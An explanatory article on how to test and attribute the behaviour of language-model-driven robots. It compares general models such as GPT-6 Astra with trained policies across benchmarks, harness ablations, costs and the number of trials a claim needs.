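The two success rates alone would not show this. Suppose only the English command had succeeded in 22 pairs, only the Yoruba command in 12, both in 62 and neither in four. The totals would still be 84 and 74, but a split as uneven as 22 to 12 happens by chance about 12% of the time, so the same ten-point gap would be much weaker evidence. If the tester compares ten languages with English, one may well look worse by luck, so the threshold should be stricter.

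The tester should score planning separately from execution. Where the skills have English descriptions, the user's language can affect the robot only through the plan. If the planner produces the same correct plan from both commands and the arm drops the cup after one of them, the language did not cause the failure. The tester can therefore run McNemar's test on whether the plans are correct, which also takes much less work because no robot has to move. A VLA writes no plan, but the tester can instead record which object the arm approached first. The 100 pairs should also include many different commands, since repeating one sentence 100 times would mostly test how the robot handles that sentence.

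### Emojis, typos, reordered feedback and questions

Huang and colleagues report that their planner also "occasionally" understood symbols and emojis. The planner has to restate an emoji, like a foreign word, before it can choose a skill, but an emoji is usually vaguer. A picture of a cup with a straw might mean a Coke, any cold drink or the cup itself. A good test would therefore count a sensible clarifying question as a success, as well as a correct guess.

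Typos are usually easier to handle, but they are riskier when they produce another plausible word. "Pick up the spnge" has one likely meaning, whereas "pick up the cap" may be a slip for "cup" or a request for the cap. Tests should include both kinds of typo, with a cap and a cup on the table. The planner may correctly interpret a misspelling in the user's instruction, but a misspelling in a skill description can distort that skill's score, as Ahn and colleagues noted for SayCan.

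The tabletop prompt always lists the robot's action, then the scene, then the robot's thought. Huang and colleagues write that the planner tolerates an occasional swap in this order, but their example is the episode in which a person inserts a new instruction in the middle of a plan. The planner handled an extra item there, but the episode doesn't show that it can handle the usual items in the wrong order.

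A real swap could do more harm. The report "[success: no]" doesn't include the name of the skill that failed, so the planner has to infer it from the report's position. If the report arrives after the next skill has begun, the planner may repeat the wrong action. An old list of objects that arrives after a new action can mislead the planner in the same way. A tester could delay one message at a time and see whether the next step changes, then repeat the test with the skill's name or a time added to each message. If these labels remove the errors, adding them permanently would be a simple fix.

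After a task, people also asked the planner questions about the scene. It often answered correctly, even when the answer depended on the robot's earlier actions. If its context records that the robot put the red block in the blue bowl, the planner can give the block's location without seeing it.

The planner can also be wrong for the same reason. If the success detector missed a dropped block, the planner will probably report that the block is in the bowl, with no sign of doubt. To find out what the answers are based on, a tester could move the block without telling the planner, or change one line of the record and leave the block alone. If the planner relies on the record, its answer will change only in the second case. For a newer planner with a camera, the more interesting test is a record that contradicts the image. The best answer may then be that the block is no longer where the robot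 put it.

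## Moving a robot without robot training

In most of the examples so far, people built or trained the robot's movements beforehand, and the language model decided when to use them. Some general models can now choose the movements too, without a trained motor policy. Zhang and colleagues mention earlier work in which GPT-4 wrote paths for a gripper, but that system relied on separate vision programs to find the objects and was tested on only 30 tasks.

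### One turn of the loop

Suppose the robot in Zhang and colleagues' simulation has to lift a pair of scissors. The model receives three camera images, one from the robot's head and one from each wrist. The text lists the position of each gripper and the arms' 12 joint angles. The model can read the joint angles but not set them. The text includes no depth measurements and no coordinates for the scissors, so the model has to estimate their position from flat images.

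The model replies by calling a function named move_eef, short for "move end-effector". An end-effector is the engineers' term for whatever is at the end of the arm. The model can set 14 numbers, but it lists only the ones that should change. To bring the right gripper down over the scissors, it might set that gripper's height to 0.83 metres and omit the other 13. It also attaches a note describing the scene and the reason for the move.

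The geometric software then plans a path for the joints and sends commands 25 times a second. If the gripper has to open or close, it does so after the arm has moved. The arm may still hit something along the planned path. If the next observation shows that a gripper is still 20 mm from its target, the model decides whether to correct it. Only the simulator determines whether the task is done.

In one successful trial, Astra noted that the gripper had closed on the scissors "rather than fully shutting", then raised them a few millimetres to test its hold before lifting them further. A SayCan robot would have needed a trained picking skill to pick them up. The system message contained some general advice about making contact with objects, which may have prompted the test lift.

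### From 5.5% to the top of a leaderboard

In July 2026, this kind of control barely worked. Berman and colleagues had general models control a simulated arm in LIBERO's kitchens, with five attempts at each of 40 tasks. On every turn, the model chose a gripper movement as seven numbers and received new images and force readings. The best model, Claude Mythos Preview, completed 5.5% of its 200 trials, and many models completed none. Understanding Robots reports 86% for MolmoAct, the specialised VLA.

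Opus 4.6 was much more likely than Opus 4 to reach the right object, touch it and grasp it, which is a sign of progress short of full success. Mythos Preview touched and grasped objects less often than Opus 4.6 but finished more tasks. Berman and colleagues explain that Opus 4.6 made more mistakes and adjustments, so a high count of touches can make a clumsy model look better than it is.

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. Jay Chooi, a co-founder of Robocurve, told the newsletter Understanding Robots that success at putting a block into a bowl rose from 5% with Anthropic's Fable 5 to 95% with Astra. The newsletter doesn't give the number of trials, but even with 20 per model, a gap this wide is unlikely to be due to chance. The comparison covers only one fairly easy task.

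RoboDojo is a much broader test, with 42 simulated tasks for a two-armed robot. Zhang and colleagues ran Astra 50 times on each task, and it succeeded in 22.48% of the 2,100 trials. The best of the 40 trained policies on the public leaderboard, a VLA called DM0.5, averaged 19.34%. With the same interface as Astra, GPT-5.5 averaged 0.88% over 2,100 trials, and DeepSeek-Flash averaged 1.92% over 420 trials.

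The roughly 25-fold gap between Astra and GPT-5.5 is evidence that success depends heavily on the model, not just on the path-planning software. Both models had the same software, prompt, cameras and limit on calls. GPT-5.5 could also give the software usable inputs, since it picked up a named object in 10 of 50 trials, compared with 42 for Astra. If the software handled most of the difficulty, the two models should have scored about the same.

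This argument is limited because the interface may still be necessary, even if it isn't sufficient, and may happen to suit Astra. The ratio also makes the gap look larger than it should, because GPT-5.5's score is so close to zero that fewer than 20 more successes could have halved the ratio. The difference of 21.6 percentage points is a steadier measure. The comparison shows that something about Astra matters but doesn't identify it. It could be Astra's vision, its ability to judge distance or its training data.

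Astra's lead over DM0.5 is less secure. It is only about three points, the trained policies did not have Astra's written task descriptions, and the lead was brief, according to Understanding Robots.

### Good at deciding, poor at fitting things together

Astra and DM0.5 reached similar averages in very different ways. These are their success rates in RoboDojo's five groups of tasks:

| Group | GPT-6 Astra | DM0.5 |
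|---|---|---|
| Open-ended instructions | 31.0% | 2.1% |
| Generalisation | 30.5% | 11.0% |
| Memory | 38.7% | 47.4% |
| Long tasks | 8.3% | 19.5% |
| Precision | 4.0% | 16.8% |

Astra did best on tasks where the robot has to work out what the instruction means. It succeeded 60% of the time at arranging digits into the largest possible number, 40% at solving an equation and 40% at stacking blocks as described in words. No trained policy exceeded 5% on any of these. But Astra never inserted the tubes into their rack, a task the best trained policy completed 59% of the time. It built the tower in 2% of trials, compared with 79% for the best trained policy. In one attempt, it knocked over the existing structure while reaching for the next block.

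A task based on mahjong separates the two abilities. In the episode that Zhang and colleagues describe, Astra correctly chose the tile that matched its opponent's, but it failed all 50 trials of the task. The best trained policy succeeded in 90%.

Astra also beat trained policies at a task that takes little understanding of language, pushing a T-shaped block into place. It succeeded 60% of the time, while no trained policy got past 1%. *Atomic Policy* (2026) found something similar with simpler tasks when it compared Astra's direct control with a system of trained skills. Astra won at pushing five blocks around a flat surface, by 98.0% to 86.3%. It lost on a tabletop task that required precise grasps, by 52.0% to 60.0%, although 50 episodes are too few to conclude much from an eight-point gap. Pushing may suit Astra because it can follow a slightly wrong push with another, whereas a slightly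 misplaced grasp often fails outright.

Astra also struggled with moving targets and two-handed work. It missed an object on a conveyor belt, and it failed to pass something from one hand to the other in a sweeping task. But the four strongest trained policies did no better. They scored zero on the conveyor task and at most 4 out of 100 on the sweeping task, while Astra scored 4 on both. Nearly every system on the leaderboard does badly on these tasks, so the results are little evidence of a weakness specific to general models. Astra's lack of precision is better evidence, because trained policies are precise. Wang, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *JustRUA*, roughly doubled Astra's precision score by changing only the harness, so part of that problem lay outside the model.

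*AgentRoboCritic* (Du, Kuang et al., 2026) examined Astra's individual actions on 12 benchmarks. Astra stated the purpose of each action, and a critic, also based on Astra, judged whether the action had achieved it. Only 0.2% of failures came from acting on a different object or in a different order from the one stated. Most failures in general manipulation were missed or lost grasps. The main problem was misalignment in tasks with tight fits and collisions in cluttered scenes.

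The critic compared each movement with Astra's own stated purpose, so the 0.2% shows only that Astra's movements rarely contradict its intentions. If Astra had meant to take the wrong can and taken it, the action would have counted as achieved. Scores on whole tasks are better evidence of whether Astra's intentions are right.

Another experiment suggests that Astra could usually work out what to do without a demonstration. Zhang and colleagues tested it on 340 scenes, with and without a demonstration of the same task in another scene. It succeeded in 22.9% of scenes without a demonstration, 17.9% with one given as pictures and gripper positions, and 12.9% with one described in words. The drop with pictures could be chance, because 48 scenes went from success to failure and 31 from failure to success, giving a McNemar statistic of 3.7, just below the usual significance threshold of 3.84. The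 descriptions probably did harm, because 52 scenes got worse and 18 got better, giving a statistic of 16.5.

On the 15 tasks that Astra had failed in every scene without help, it succeeded in two of 300 attempts when given either kind of demonstration. This would be expected if Astra already understood the tasks but failed to carry them out, although Zhang and colleagues did not test this explanation directly. One example may also be too few, since Astra did benefit from studying a set of examples in advance in *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?*.

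### Claude, Gemini and newer GPT models

By October, Astra had company. Espinola, Zhang and Xiang (2026), in *From Reasoning to Action*, tested six general models on ten of LIBERO's longer tasks, with ten starting positions for each. They tried three levels of reasoning effort per model, for 1,800 attempts in all. These are the best results for the five models that completed anything, with costs worked out from the published totals:

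| Model | Success | Cost per attempt | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 44% | $7.09 | $16 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 43% | $7.84 | $18 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 33% | $1.80 | $5 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 33% | $1.64 | $5 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 12% | $3.09 | $26 |

The first two are effectively tied. Argon hit a limit on calls, spending or output in 41 of its 100 attempts, compared with three for Astra, so Argon might have come first with looser limits. The sixth model, GPT-6 Luna, never succeeded.

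The rise from 5.5% in July to 44% in October can't be credited entirely to better models, because the tasks and harness were different. Espinola and colleagues also gave every model eight general rules for handling objects, such as lifting an item a few centimetres to check the grasp. The gap between Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 is better evidence of progress in the models, since both worked under the same conditions. More reasoning raised Opus 5.5's score from 9% to 33%, while Opus 5 got worse at the highest reasoning setting.

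Across all the models, putting two groceries into a basket succeeded in 50% to 58% of attempts. Putting a mug in the microwave and closing the door succeeded once in 180 attempts. No model ever placed two mugs on two plates, or a mug on a plate with a pudding to its right. The arm contributed to these failures because it moved, on average, only about two thirds of the commanded distance.

The models made wrong choices here too. In one attempt, Opus 5.5 was asked to put alphabet soup and tomato sauce in the basket, but it put in the sauce and a bottle of ketchup and declared the task finished. The models declared the task finished too early in 287 of the 1,400 failed attempts.

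A second comparison, by Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier LLMs Enter the World of Robotics*, used a benchmark called RoboColiseum. Its scores include credit for partly completed tasks:

| Controller | Following instructions | Spatial reasoning | General manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 96.6 | 82.5 | 46.7 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 99.4 | 78.3 | 45.9 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 95.5 | 77.7 | 40.0 |
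| Gemini 4 Argon | 85.9 | 69.4 | 38.8 |
| Best listed trained policy | 89.6 | 74.4 | 66.1 |

The last row combines the highest score in each column, so it doesn't describe a single policy. Argon ran at medium reasoning effort because it was too slow at the high setting, and this may have lowered its scores. The pattern of scores is much the same as on RoboDojo, even though the models come from three companies and the harness is different. All four models did worse at general manipulation than every trained policy listed, and none could stack bowls, mainly because they kept failing to grasp the rim.

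The newest models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, may do better. Both were released in November, and there seem to be no published results yet for either one controlling a robot this way.

### Did anyone teach them?

Nobody trained these models on the robot for the tests, but Zhang and colleagues acknowledge they can't rule out that Astra's earlier training included related material.

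*Embo-Harness* (2026) tested for signs of robot training in Astra by changing the form of its commands. On 20 RoboLab tasks, Astra's success rate fell to 20% when it had to set joint angles, and to 40% when it had to write out a series of small movements instead of a destination. The paper takes these large drops as a sign that Astra's skill does not come mainly from robot actions learned in training.

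That is suggestive, but a model trained on gripper positions, as RT-2 was, might also struggle with joint angles. The size of the drop also varies. Huang, Wang and colleagues ran a small test, mostly of simple pick-ups, in which Astra completed eight of ten tasks with joint commands and nine of ten with gripper targets.

Perhaps better evidence is that several companies' models have the ability. If only Astra could do this, a private collection of robot recordings at OpenAI would be a natural explanation. By October, models from Anthropic and Google were close behind Astra or level with it. All three companies could have added robot data at about the same time, but a general improvement in judging space from images seems at least as likely.

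### Half an hour to pick up a block

Speed is the most obvious practical problem. With the full harness that Huang, Wang and colleagues built, Astra took an average of 32.5 minutes per task on the ten mostly simple tasks. It made about 17 decisions per task, so each decision took nearly two minutes. Putting a block in a box took between 47 and 84 minutes. By comparison, Understanding Robots reports that π0, Physical Intelligence's first VLA, takes 73 milliseconds to produce one second of movement.

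Benchmarks can hide how long a language model takes to choose an action, because a simulator can pause until the model responds. A real conveyor belt keeps moving in the meantime, and a cup that has started to tip will fall long before the next decision.

Price looks easier to reduce. Each call resends the history of the attempt, so costs mount with every decision. $16 is a lot to pay for a task such as putting two groceries in a basket, but GPT-6.1 Sol and Opus 5.5 achieved three quarters of Astra's success rate for about a quarter of the price. At low reasoning effort, Argon still succeeded 34% of the time for about $2 an attempt.

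### Will general models replace specialised ones?

Isola makes the most ambitious case for general models. Engineers now give each kind of robot its own model, which is slow work. If a model in the cloud can operate any machine that exposes its sensors and motors, a software update could make a robot intelligent with no new hardware. He mainly argues that the ability would spread quickly, and he concedes that dedicated systems still perform far better. Chong Zhang, a doctoral student at ETH Zurich, told Understanding Robots that one large model could "totally" end up doing both the reasoning and the movement.

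Zeyu Shen, a doctoral student at Princeton, doubts that Astra will "just take over everything". Shen argues that it is too slow, reacts poorly to sudden changes and is far too large to run on board, so a robot would need a small local model in case the connection dropped. Understanding Robots puts the largest VLAs in wide use at about 15 billion parameters, while estimates for models like Astra run to trillions.

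The two sides disagree about whether general training will keep improving precision and speed as it has improved judgement. The trend since July supports Isola, but the manipulation scores and the limited results on real hardware support the sceptics. Before halting their real-robot trials for safety, Zhang and colleagues had kept 33 attempts at 12 tasks, and one of these, at stacking bowls, fully succeeded. The attempts were selected from around the time of the halt, so they don't give a fair success rate. In tests by Huang, Wang and colleagues, Astra slowly picked up cups and stacked blocks with a real robot, but it folded a towel only after they added depth measurements.

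For now, combining the two kinds of model may work best. In July, MolmoAct did worse on familiar tasks when any of the general models supervised it than when it worked alone, partly because the supervisors overrode good suggestions. Results were better by October. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* reports that Astra did substantially better when it reviewed and corrected movements proposed by π0.5 than when it worked alone, though this took considerable computation.

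A warehouse that packs the same box all day has little reason to use a general model that takes two minutes to plan each movement. Such a model makes more sense in a laboratory that needs an unusual job done twice, where nobody wants to collect demonstrations for it and half an hour is an acceptable wait.

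## Finding which part of the system produces the behaviour

A robot that hangs a mug on a rack relies on a planner, a harness, cameras and path-planning software, and often on a motor policy or a person as well. Researchers usually find out what each contributes through an ablation, an experiment that removes or replaces one component and keeps everything else the same. For example, they can run the same model in different harnesses to see how much the surrounding software matters, or change only the model to see how much the choice of model matters.

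Pikus, Saunders and colleagues (2026) made both comparisons in *Pretraining Knows What, Simulation Teaches How*, using a pair of real robot arms on ten tasks. Their own harness finds the objects the model names, measures their positions with depth cameras and reports them as numbers. They also ran GPT-6 Astra in Robocurve's harness and Qwen 3.6 27B, a much smaller open model, in their own.

| Planner | Pikus and colleagues' harness | Robocurve's harness |
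|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 29 of 30 | 11 of 30 |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 5 of 30 | – |

Replacing the model reduced the number of successes by 24, and replacing the harness reduced it by 18. These losses add up to 42, more than the original 29 successes, because many of the successes needed both a capable model and a helpful harness. Asking what percentage of the result is due to Astra therefore makes little sense. An ablation can support the narrower claim that a component matters in a particular setup.

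### Where the first error occurs

Before removing any part of the system, it helps to know where attempts go wrong. Huang and colleagues traced Inner Monologue's failures to planning errors, control errors and success-detection errors. Suppose a user asks for a Coke and the robot comes back with nothing. The planner may have sent it to look for a Sprite, or the gripper may have missed the can. If the gripper missed but the success detector reported a success, the robot leaves without the can. This looks like a planning error, although the planner's decision was sensible given the report it received. It is best to count the first error in each attempt, since it often causes the rest.

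Pikus and colleagues did this kind of sorting for Qwen, which completed only 8.3% of the tasks on a simulated benchmark. Its plans had the right objects, destination and order in 95% of scenes, but only 36% of its movement commands were correct. The controller rejected 32% of the commands as physically impossible, 15% had the right aim but the wrong pose, and 16% were pointless, such as moving an empty gripper across the table.

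They then trained Qwen on 40 simple simulated tasks, using its own successful attempts and no examples from a stronger model. The share of correct movement commands rose to 85% and task success rose to 74.0%, while the trained and untrained versions still agreed on objects, destination and order in more than 90% of scenes. This is good evidence that the training improved movement and left understanding mostly unchanged. On the real arms, the trained model could also play a checkmate in one move, although the training contained no chess. The choice of move must have come from the language model's earlier training, and the ability to pick up the piece must have come largely from the simulation.

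### People and scripts inside the loop

It is harder to tell which component produces a behaviour when one of the components is a person. Inner Monologue relied on a person for scene descriptions in the kitchen and on the simulator's exact data for progress reports on the tabletop. A person can recognise a can half hidden behind a box and will naturally use a name the planner knows, whereas an object detector may miss the can or call it a cup. The results with this feedback therefore show what the planner can do with nearly perfect perception.

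A researcher could measure the person's contribution by recording the typed lists, rerunning the trials with lists from an object detector, and comparing the plans. If the plans get worse, part of the original success came from the person.

Human help is also common in newer tests. For the real-robot trials in *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?*, people wrote Astra a description of each setup, which could include camera positions, joint limits and, on some robots, suitable places to grip an object. A robot with human-like hands picked up a toy in all three trials, but a person had written the grasp scripts, and Astra had to decide when and where to use them. Running the scripts from a fixed position without Astra would show how much that decision mattered.

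### One model, five RoboLab scores

RoboLab-120 is a set of simulated tabletop tasks that NVIDIA designed so researchers could test different robots. Astra's published scores on it range from 57.1% to 74.8%.

The Joint Research Team's *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* reports the lowest score, and the team also ran the benchmark with its tenfold step budget. NVIDIA researchers tested Astra in two setups, according to unwire.hk's *OpenAI 解散機械人團隊 GPT-6 Astra 模擬成功率 74.8% 勝專用模型 51%* (2026). One setup, called Agentic Policy, ran in a persistent session of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Pikus and colleagues adapted the benchmark to a robot with two arms.

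| Run | Main features | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Joint Research Team, usual steps | New session for each trial, no demonstrations | 57.1% |
| NVIDIA, Direct Policy | Direct control by prompting | 66.3% |
| Joint Research Team, more steps | As in its first run, with up to ten times the steps | 69.2% |
| Pikus and colleagues | Two arms, depth cameras, software that locates objects | 72.2% |
| NVIDIA, Agentic Policy | Persistent Codex session | 74.8% |

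The Joint Research Team's two scores give the clearest comparison. The longer runs continue the same trials past the usual limit, so the whole gain must come from the extra steps. Nobody can say why NVIDIA's Direct Policy scored 9.2 points more than the Joint Research Team's shorter runs, because two laboratories built the systems separately. The two-armed score comes from a different robot, so it isn't directly comparable with the others.

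NVIDIA's two setups share a model and a laboratory, but the Codex version uses far more computation. It processed 30.9 million tokens per successful task, at a cost of about $36.40, compared with $1.96 for Direct Policy. If those costs include the failed attempts, 100 tasks would cost about $2,720 with Codex and $130 with Direct Policy, and each of the 8.5 additional successes would cost roughly $305. Some of the gain may come simply from using more computation.

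The choice of harness also affects the size of Astra's lead over specialised models. The best specialised model on the RoboLab leaderboard scored 51.0%, and NVIDIA's own runs gave 36.8% for its Cosmos3-Nano-Policy and 28.0% for π0.5. Even Astra's lowest score is higher than all of these, so its lead doesn't depend on picking the best harness. But its lead over the leaderboard's best model is about 6 or 24 points, depending on which Astra score is used.

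### Changing the harness one piece at a time

Wang and colleagues suspected that much of Astra's reported clumsiness on RoboDojo came from the harness. They kept Astra fixed and changed the software in stages, running 111 trials covering all 42 tasks at each stage. The scores below include credit for partly completed tasks.

| Change, added to those above it | Score | Cost per trial |
|---|---|---|
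| Official harness | 29.7 | – |
| Keep every image from the trial, in a Codex session | 34.7 | $3.76 |
| Stop each movement after 20 control steps | 38.0 | $4.94 |
| Report the robot's grip readings | 39.8 | $5.51 |
| Add depth estimated from ordinary images | 42.4 | $7.74 |
| Let the model compute 3D positions in code, with no limit on decisions | 50.3 | $12.53 |

The path-planning software occasionally returned an unstable path that swung the arm across the table. This fault had nothing to do with Astra's judgement, though anyone watching the earlier videos could easily have blamed the model. In the official harness, the whole movement ran before Astra saw another image. The new harness solved the problem by stopping the arm after about 0.8 seconds so that Astra can look again. The score on precision tasks rose from 9.4 to 25.0 with this change, about the level of DM0.5.

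Depth images reduced the number of times the gripper closed on nothing from 41 to 16 over 42 trials, even though the estimated depth could be off by tens of centimetres. But when the researchers also drew suggested grasp points on the images, the score fell from 42.4 to 30.9. Raising Astra's reasoning effort from medium to high didn't help either, with scores of 38.0 and 37.4.

Each gain in the table is measured against the harness as it stood just before that change, and the same change might add more or less on its own. The 7.9-point gain in the last row is the combined effect of the coordinate code and the removal of the decision limit. Wang and colleagues chose which changes to keep based on scores on these same 111 trials, which favours changes that happened to do well on them. The final score might be somewhat lower on new trials.

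Information about the robot's own body can also affect performance. *Robot Manipulation with GPT-6-Astra* (2026) tested Astra on pressing an elevator button with a small mobile robot. In 30 simulated trials, a full description of the robot's geometry and cameras cut the average completion time by 57.4%, compared with the control interface alone. Giving Astra images from earlier experience, matched with records of the robot's actions and positions, cut it by 68.6%. During these experiments, Astra also wrote a short program that used camera feedback to guide the movement. The first time Astra writes such a program, it is evidence of the planner's ability. If researchers then save the program and supply it to later trials, it becomes part of the harness, and those trials no longer test whether Astra would think of it.

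### Robocurve's bottle test

The same question arises in a Robocurve experiment in which real robot arms had to stand three bottles upright. Robocurve used Codex to develop tools that let Astra change the speed of its movements and send several commands without waiting for another response from the model. Laurente-Ticong, in *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark*, reports the results:

| | Original controls | Modified controls |
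|---|---|---|
| Successes | 5 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Median time | 16.6 minutes | 4 minutes |
| Average model cost per attempt | $164.34 | $12.72 |

If the controls made no difference, a split at least this uneven would occur about 3% of the time, so the rise in successes is probably real. The improvements in time and cost are less likely to be due to chance, and are what one would expect from sending fewer, larger requests.

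The reason more attempts succeeded remains unclear. Both versions had the same limit on calls to the model, but the modified robot could fit several commands into each call while the original could fit only one, so it may have been able to move more within that limit. Faster movement could also have helped it finish in time. Robocurve could separate these explanations by giving the original controls more calls, and by testing the speed setting and the grouped commands one at a time.

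### Several models in one harness

Changing the model while keeping the harness fixed also makes a large difference. Zhang and colleagues found a 25-fold spread between models on RoboDojo. On Pikus and colleagues' two-armed version of RoboLab, Astra scored 72.2%, Claude Opus 5.5 61.2% and the untrained Qwen 8.3%.

More recently, Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, had nine models write code to control the same simulated humanoid, while a separate controller kept the robot balanced. According to Laurente-Ticong, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 71.0 out of 100, Claude Fable 5.2 57.5 and the older GPT-6 Astra 46.1. The gap of almost 25 points between the two versions of Astra is fairly good evidence that the newer model is better, since the robot, the tasks and the balance controller were the same.

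Even so, the models did not start the scored attempts with identical contexts. Each one first had five practice runs per task and could save instructions for itself, so a model that saved better instructions had better help. This is a fair way to compare what models can achieve with practice, but it can't show how they would do on their first attempt at a task, which is usually what people mean by untaught behaviour.

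Failures that all the models share can also help locate the cause. None of the nine models got any laundry into the washing machine, and they placed a total of five dishes in 90 dishwasher trials. Whenever a model got a box onto a shelf, the robot had pressed it between its palms without closing its fingers. This pattern suggests that the hand or its controls may be at fault, although the models could all be bad at grasping for the same reason. Testing the same models with a different hand would help distinguish between these explanations.

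### Supervising a VLA

It is especially hard to tell which component is responsible for a result when a planner and a VLA both influence every movement. In the supervision tests by Berman and colleagues, every general model made MolmoAct less successful on the 40 standard LIBERO tasks.

To find out why, the researchers measured each model's follow rate, the share of commands in which it passed on all seven of MolmoAct's numbers unchanged. Opus 4.5 and 4.6 had the highest follow rates on these tasks. Mythos Preview overrode MolmoAct more often and did worse than either, because it did so in cases where following MolmoAct would have worked.

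Some arithmetic shows why it is so hard to improve on a good policy. Let v be the VLA's success rate on its own, d the share of its successes that the supervisor spoils, and r the share of its failures that the supervisor rescues. Then:

success rate of the pair = v(1 − d) + (1 − v)r

This is higher than v only if r ÷ d is greater than v ÷ (1 − v). At MolmoAct's reported 86%, the supervisor has to rescue failures at more than six times the rate at which it spoils successes. If it spoils 10% of the successes, it has to rescue about 61% of the failures to keep the overall success rate at 86%.

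The three tasks that MolmoAct could never complete alone remove this handicap, since there are no successes to spoil. They also show whether a model with a high follow rate is selecting good proposals or accepting them regardless of quality. Opus 4 and 4.1 followed MolmoAct about as often on these tasks as on the familiar ones, even though its proposals were failing. Opus 4.5, 4.6 and 4.7 followed it much less. Berman and colleagues conclude that the newer models were better at detecting that the policy was failing, even when they couldn't correct it.

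MolmoAct alone never succeeded on the three tasks. Opus 4.5, Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 had some success, but only Mythos Preview completed a significant portion of the tasks. Although Mythos Preview interfered too much on tasks MolmoAct could already do, it was the most useful model on these three. The exact ranking is uncertain with 36 trials per model, but a test on familiar tasks alone would have missed this ability.

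The follow rate can overstate or understate the supervising model's influence. It counts a trivial change to one number as deviating, but it counts a model as following if it rewords the VLA's instruction and then accepts every movement, even though the new wording may have changed the whole course of the attempt. The measure also gives every command equal weight. In *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies* (2026), Astra reviewed movements proposed by π0.5. The robot followed π0.5 in 85.6% of control steps, and Astra generated or corrected the other 14.4%. These percentages don't measure how much each model contributed to the result, because one correction just before the gripper closes can decide the attempt. In a simulator, researchers could copy the scene at each override, run it once with the VLA's movement and once with the supervisor's, and compare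 the outcomes.

*Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* tried several ways of combining Astra with π0.5 on RoboDojo, after π0.5 had received training for the benchmark:

| Who controlled the robot | Success |
|---|---|
| π0.5 alone | 6.9% |
| π0.5, with sub-goals written by Astra | 5.8% |
| Astra alone | 15.6% |
| Astra, reviewing four of π0.5's movements at a time | 25.8% |
| Astra alone, after studying demonstrations | 29.7% |
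| Astra with both demonstrations and π0.5's movements | 54.2% |

Giving π0.5 sub-goals in words did not improve results, presumably because π0.5 still carried them out unchecked. Reviewing the movements before the arm made them helped a great deal. Combining the demonstrations with π0.5 also helped more than their separate gains would suggest, although the combined version processed about 7.5 times as many tokens as Astra alone.

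These results look much better than the July results with MolmoAct. Astra is a stronger model than the ones tested then, but π0.5 was also far worse at RoboDojo than MolmoAct was at LIBERO. With v at 6.9%, a supervisor could spoil half of the policy's successes and still raise the overall success rate by rescuing 4% of its failures. Part of the improvement may therefore come from pairing the planner with a weaker policy. Supervising MolmoAct with Astra on the old LIBERO tasks would show how much the supervisors have improved.

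### The cursor and the compass

Berman and colleagues also looked for the weak point in the models' direct control of the arm by adding one visual aid at a time. Depth maps and images with labelled outlines around the objects made little difference, but a cursor, shown as a small red X on the gripper camera's image, helped. The model could move the cursor to get the name of the object under it and the distance to that point. On ten tasks with five trials each, Mythos Preview's success rate rose from 6% to 32% (3 to 16 of 50 trials), and every other model also improved a lot.

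A depth map also contains distances, but it shows them as colours across a whole image, while the cursor gives the model the distance for the point it marks as a number. The model apparently lacked a precise way to connect a spot in the picture with a place the gripper could go. The coordinate code in Wang and colleagues' harness does a similar job. On a real robot, such a cursor would need a depth sensor and software to recognise objects, and both can be wrong.

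In the navigation tests with walking robots, the most useful aid by far was a compass, a line of text with the robot's heading in degrees. It improved every configuration. Berman and colleagues infer that the models mainly needed better orientation rather than a different view of the scene.

Another experiment replaced the camera images with written descriptions by Gemini 3.1. Older Claude models did better with the descriptions, which suggests that they were poor at reading positions from images. Opus 4.6 and 4.7 did slightly worse, so they were getting something from the images that the text left out. The effect of depth images may also depend on the model. They didn't help the July models but did help Astra in the autumn, though the harnesses differed as well. A developer who switches to a new model should repeat the ablations before relying on the old results.

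### A minimum set of comparisons

Suppose a developer reports that a planner uncovers a bowl before putting a block in it, although nobody mentioned the cover. Five runs from the same starting scenes would provide much of the evidence needed to tell whether the planner produced this behaviour.

| Run | What it means if the robot still uncovers the bowl |
|---|---|
| The full system | The behaviour occurs, and its rate is the baseline |
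| The same harness with a weaker planner | The harness or motor policy may be doing most of the work |
| No planner, with the user's instruction going straight to the motor policy | The motor policy can do it alone |
| The same planner without hints, typed object lists or special tools | The planner doesn't depend on that help |
| The same planner in a second harness | The behaviour isn't peculiar to one harness |

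The evidence that the planner produces the behaviour is strong if the behaviour becomes rare with a weaker planner or none, but still occurs without the help and in the second harness. If the behaviour disappears only when the object list is removed, the planner may still be choosing well, but the claim should mention the list.

In some systems, the planner sets every gripper position, so there is no motor policy to run alone. In those systems, the developer can record the movements from a successful trial and replay them in new scenes. If the replay also succeeds, the new scenes required very little decision-making.

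Replacing information is often better than deleting it. A planner whose feedback is deleted may fail simply because its context looks unfamiliar. This happened in Berman and colleagues' truncation test, where models that lost their first turn got stuck in loops. Substituting an object list from a different trial keeps the format and removes only the useful content.

All five runs should have the same limits on calls, steps and movement, or the comparison will have the same problem as the bottle test. The scorer should record whether the robot uncovered the bowl separately from whether the block ended up inside, since a dropped block doesn't show which part of the system came up with moving the cover.

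If the developer can make only one of the comparisons, it should probably be the run without the planner. Generalist's GEN-1.5 removed the paper from its bowl without a general model directing it, and a motor policy that can do the same would be enough to refute the claim.

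## How many trials a claim needs

Each of these comparisons produces a count, such as 19 successes in 20 attempts. Whether the count is enough evidence depends on the claim. A developer who reports that a robot uncovers a bowl may mean that it did so once, that it does so in a certain share of attempts, or that it does so reliably.

| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| The behaviour occurred | One complete record of an attempt, including the context the model received |
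| It occurs at a certain rate | The number of successes and of all attempts, in scenes chosen before anyone saw the results |
| It is reliable enough to depend on | Often hundreds of attempts with almost no failures, in the conditions where people will use the robot |

One filmed success supports only the first claim, but it can still be useful because it shows that the task is possible for the system. Zhang and colleagues write that their examples of Astra's behaviours "do not quantify their frequency", and the same is true of most of the Inner Monologue episodes.

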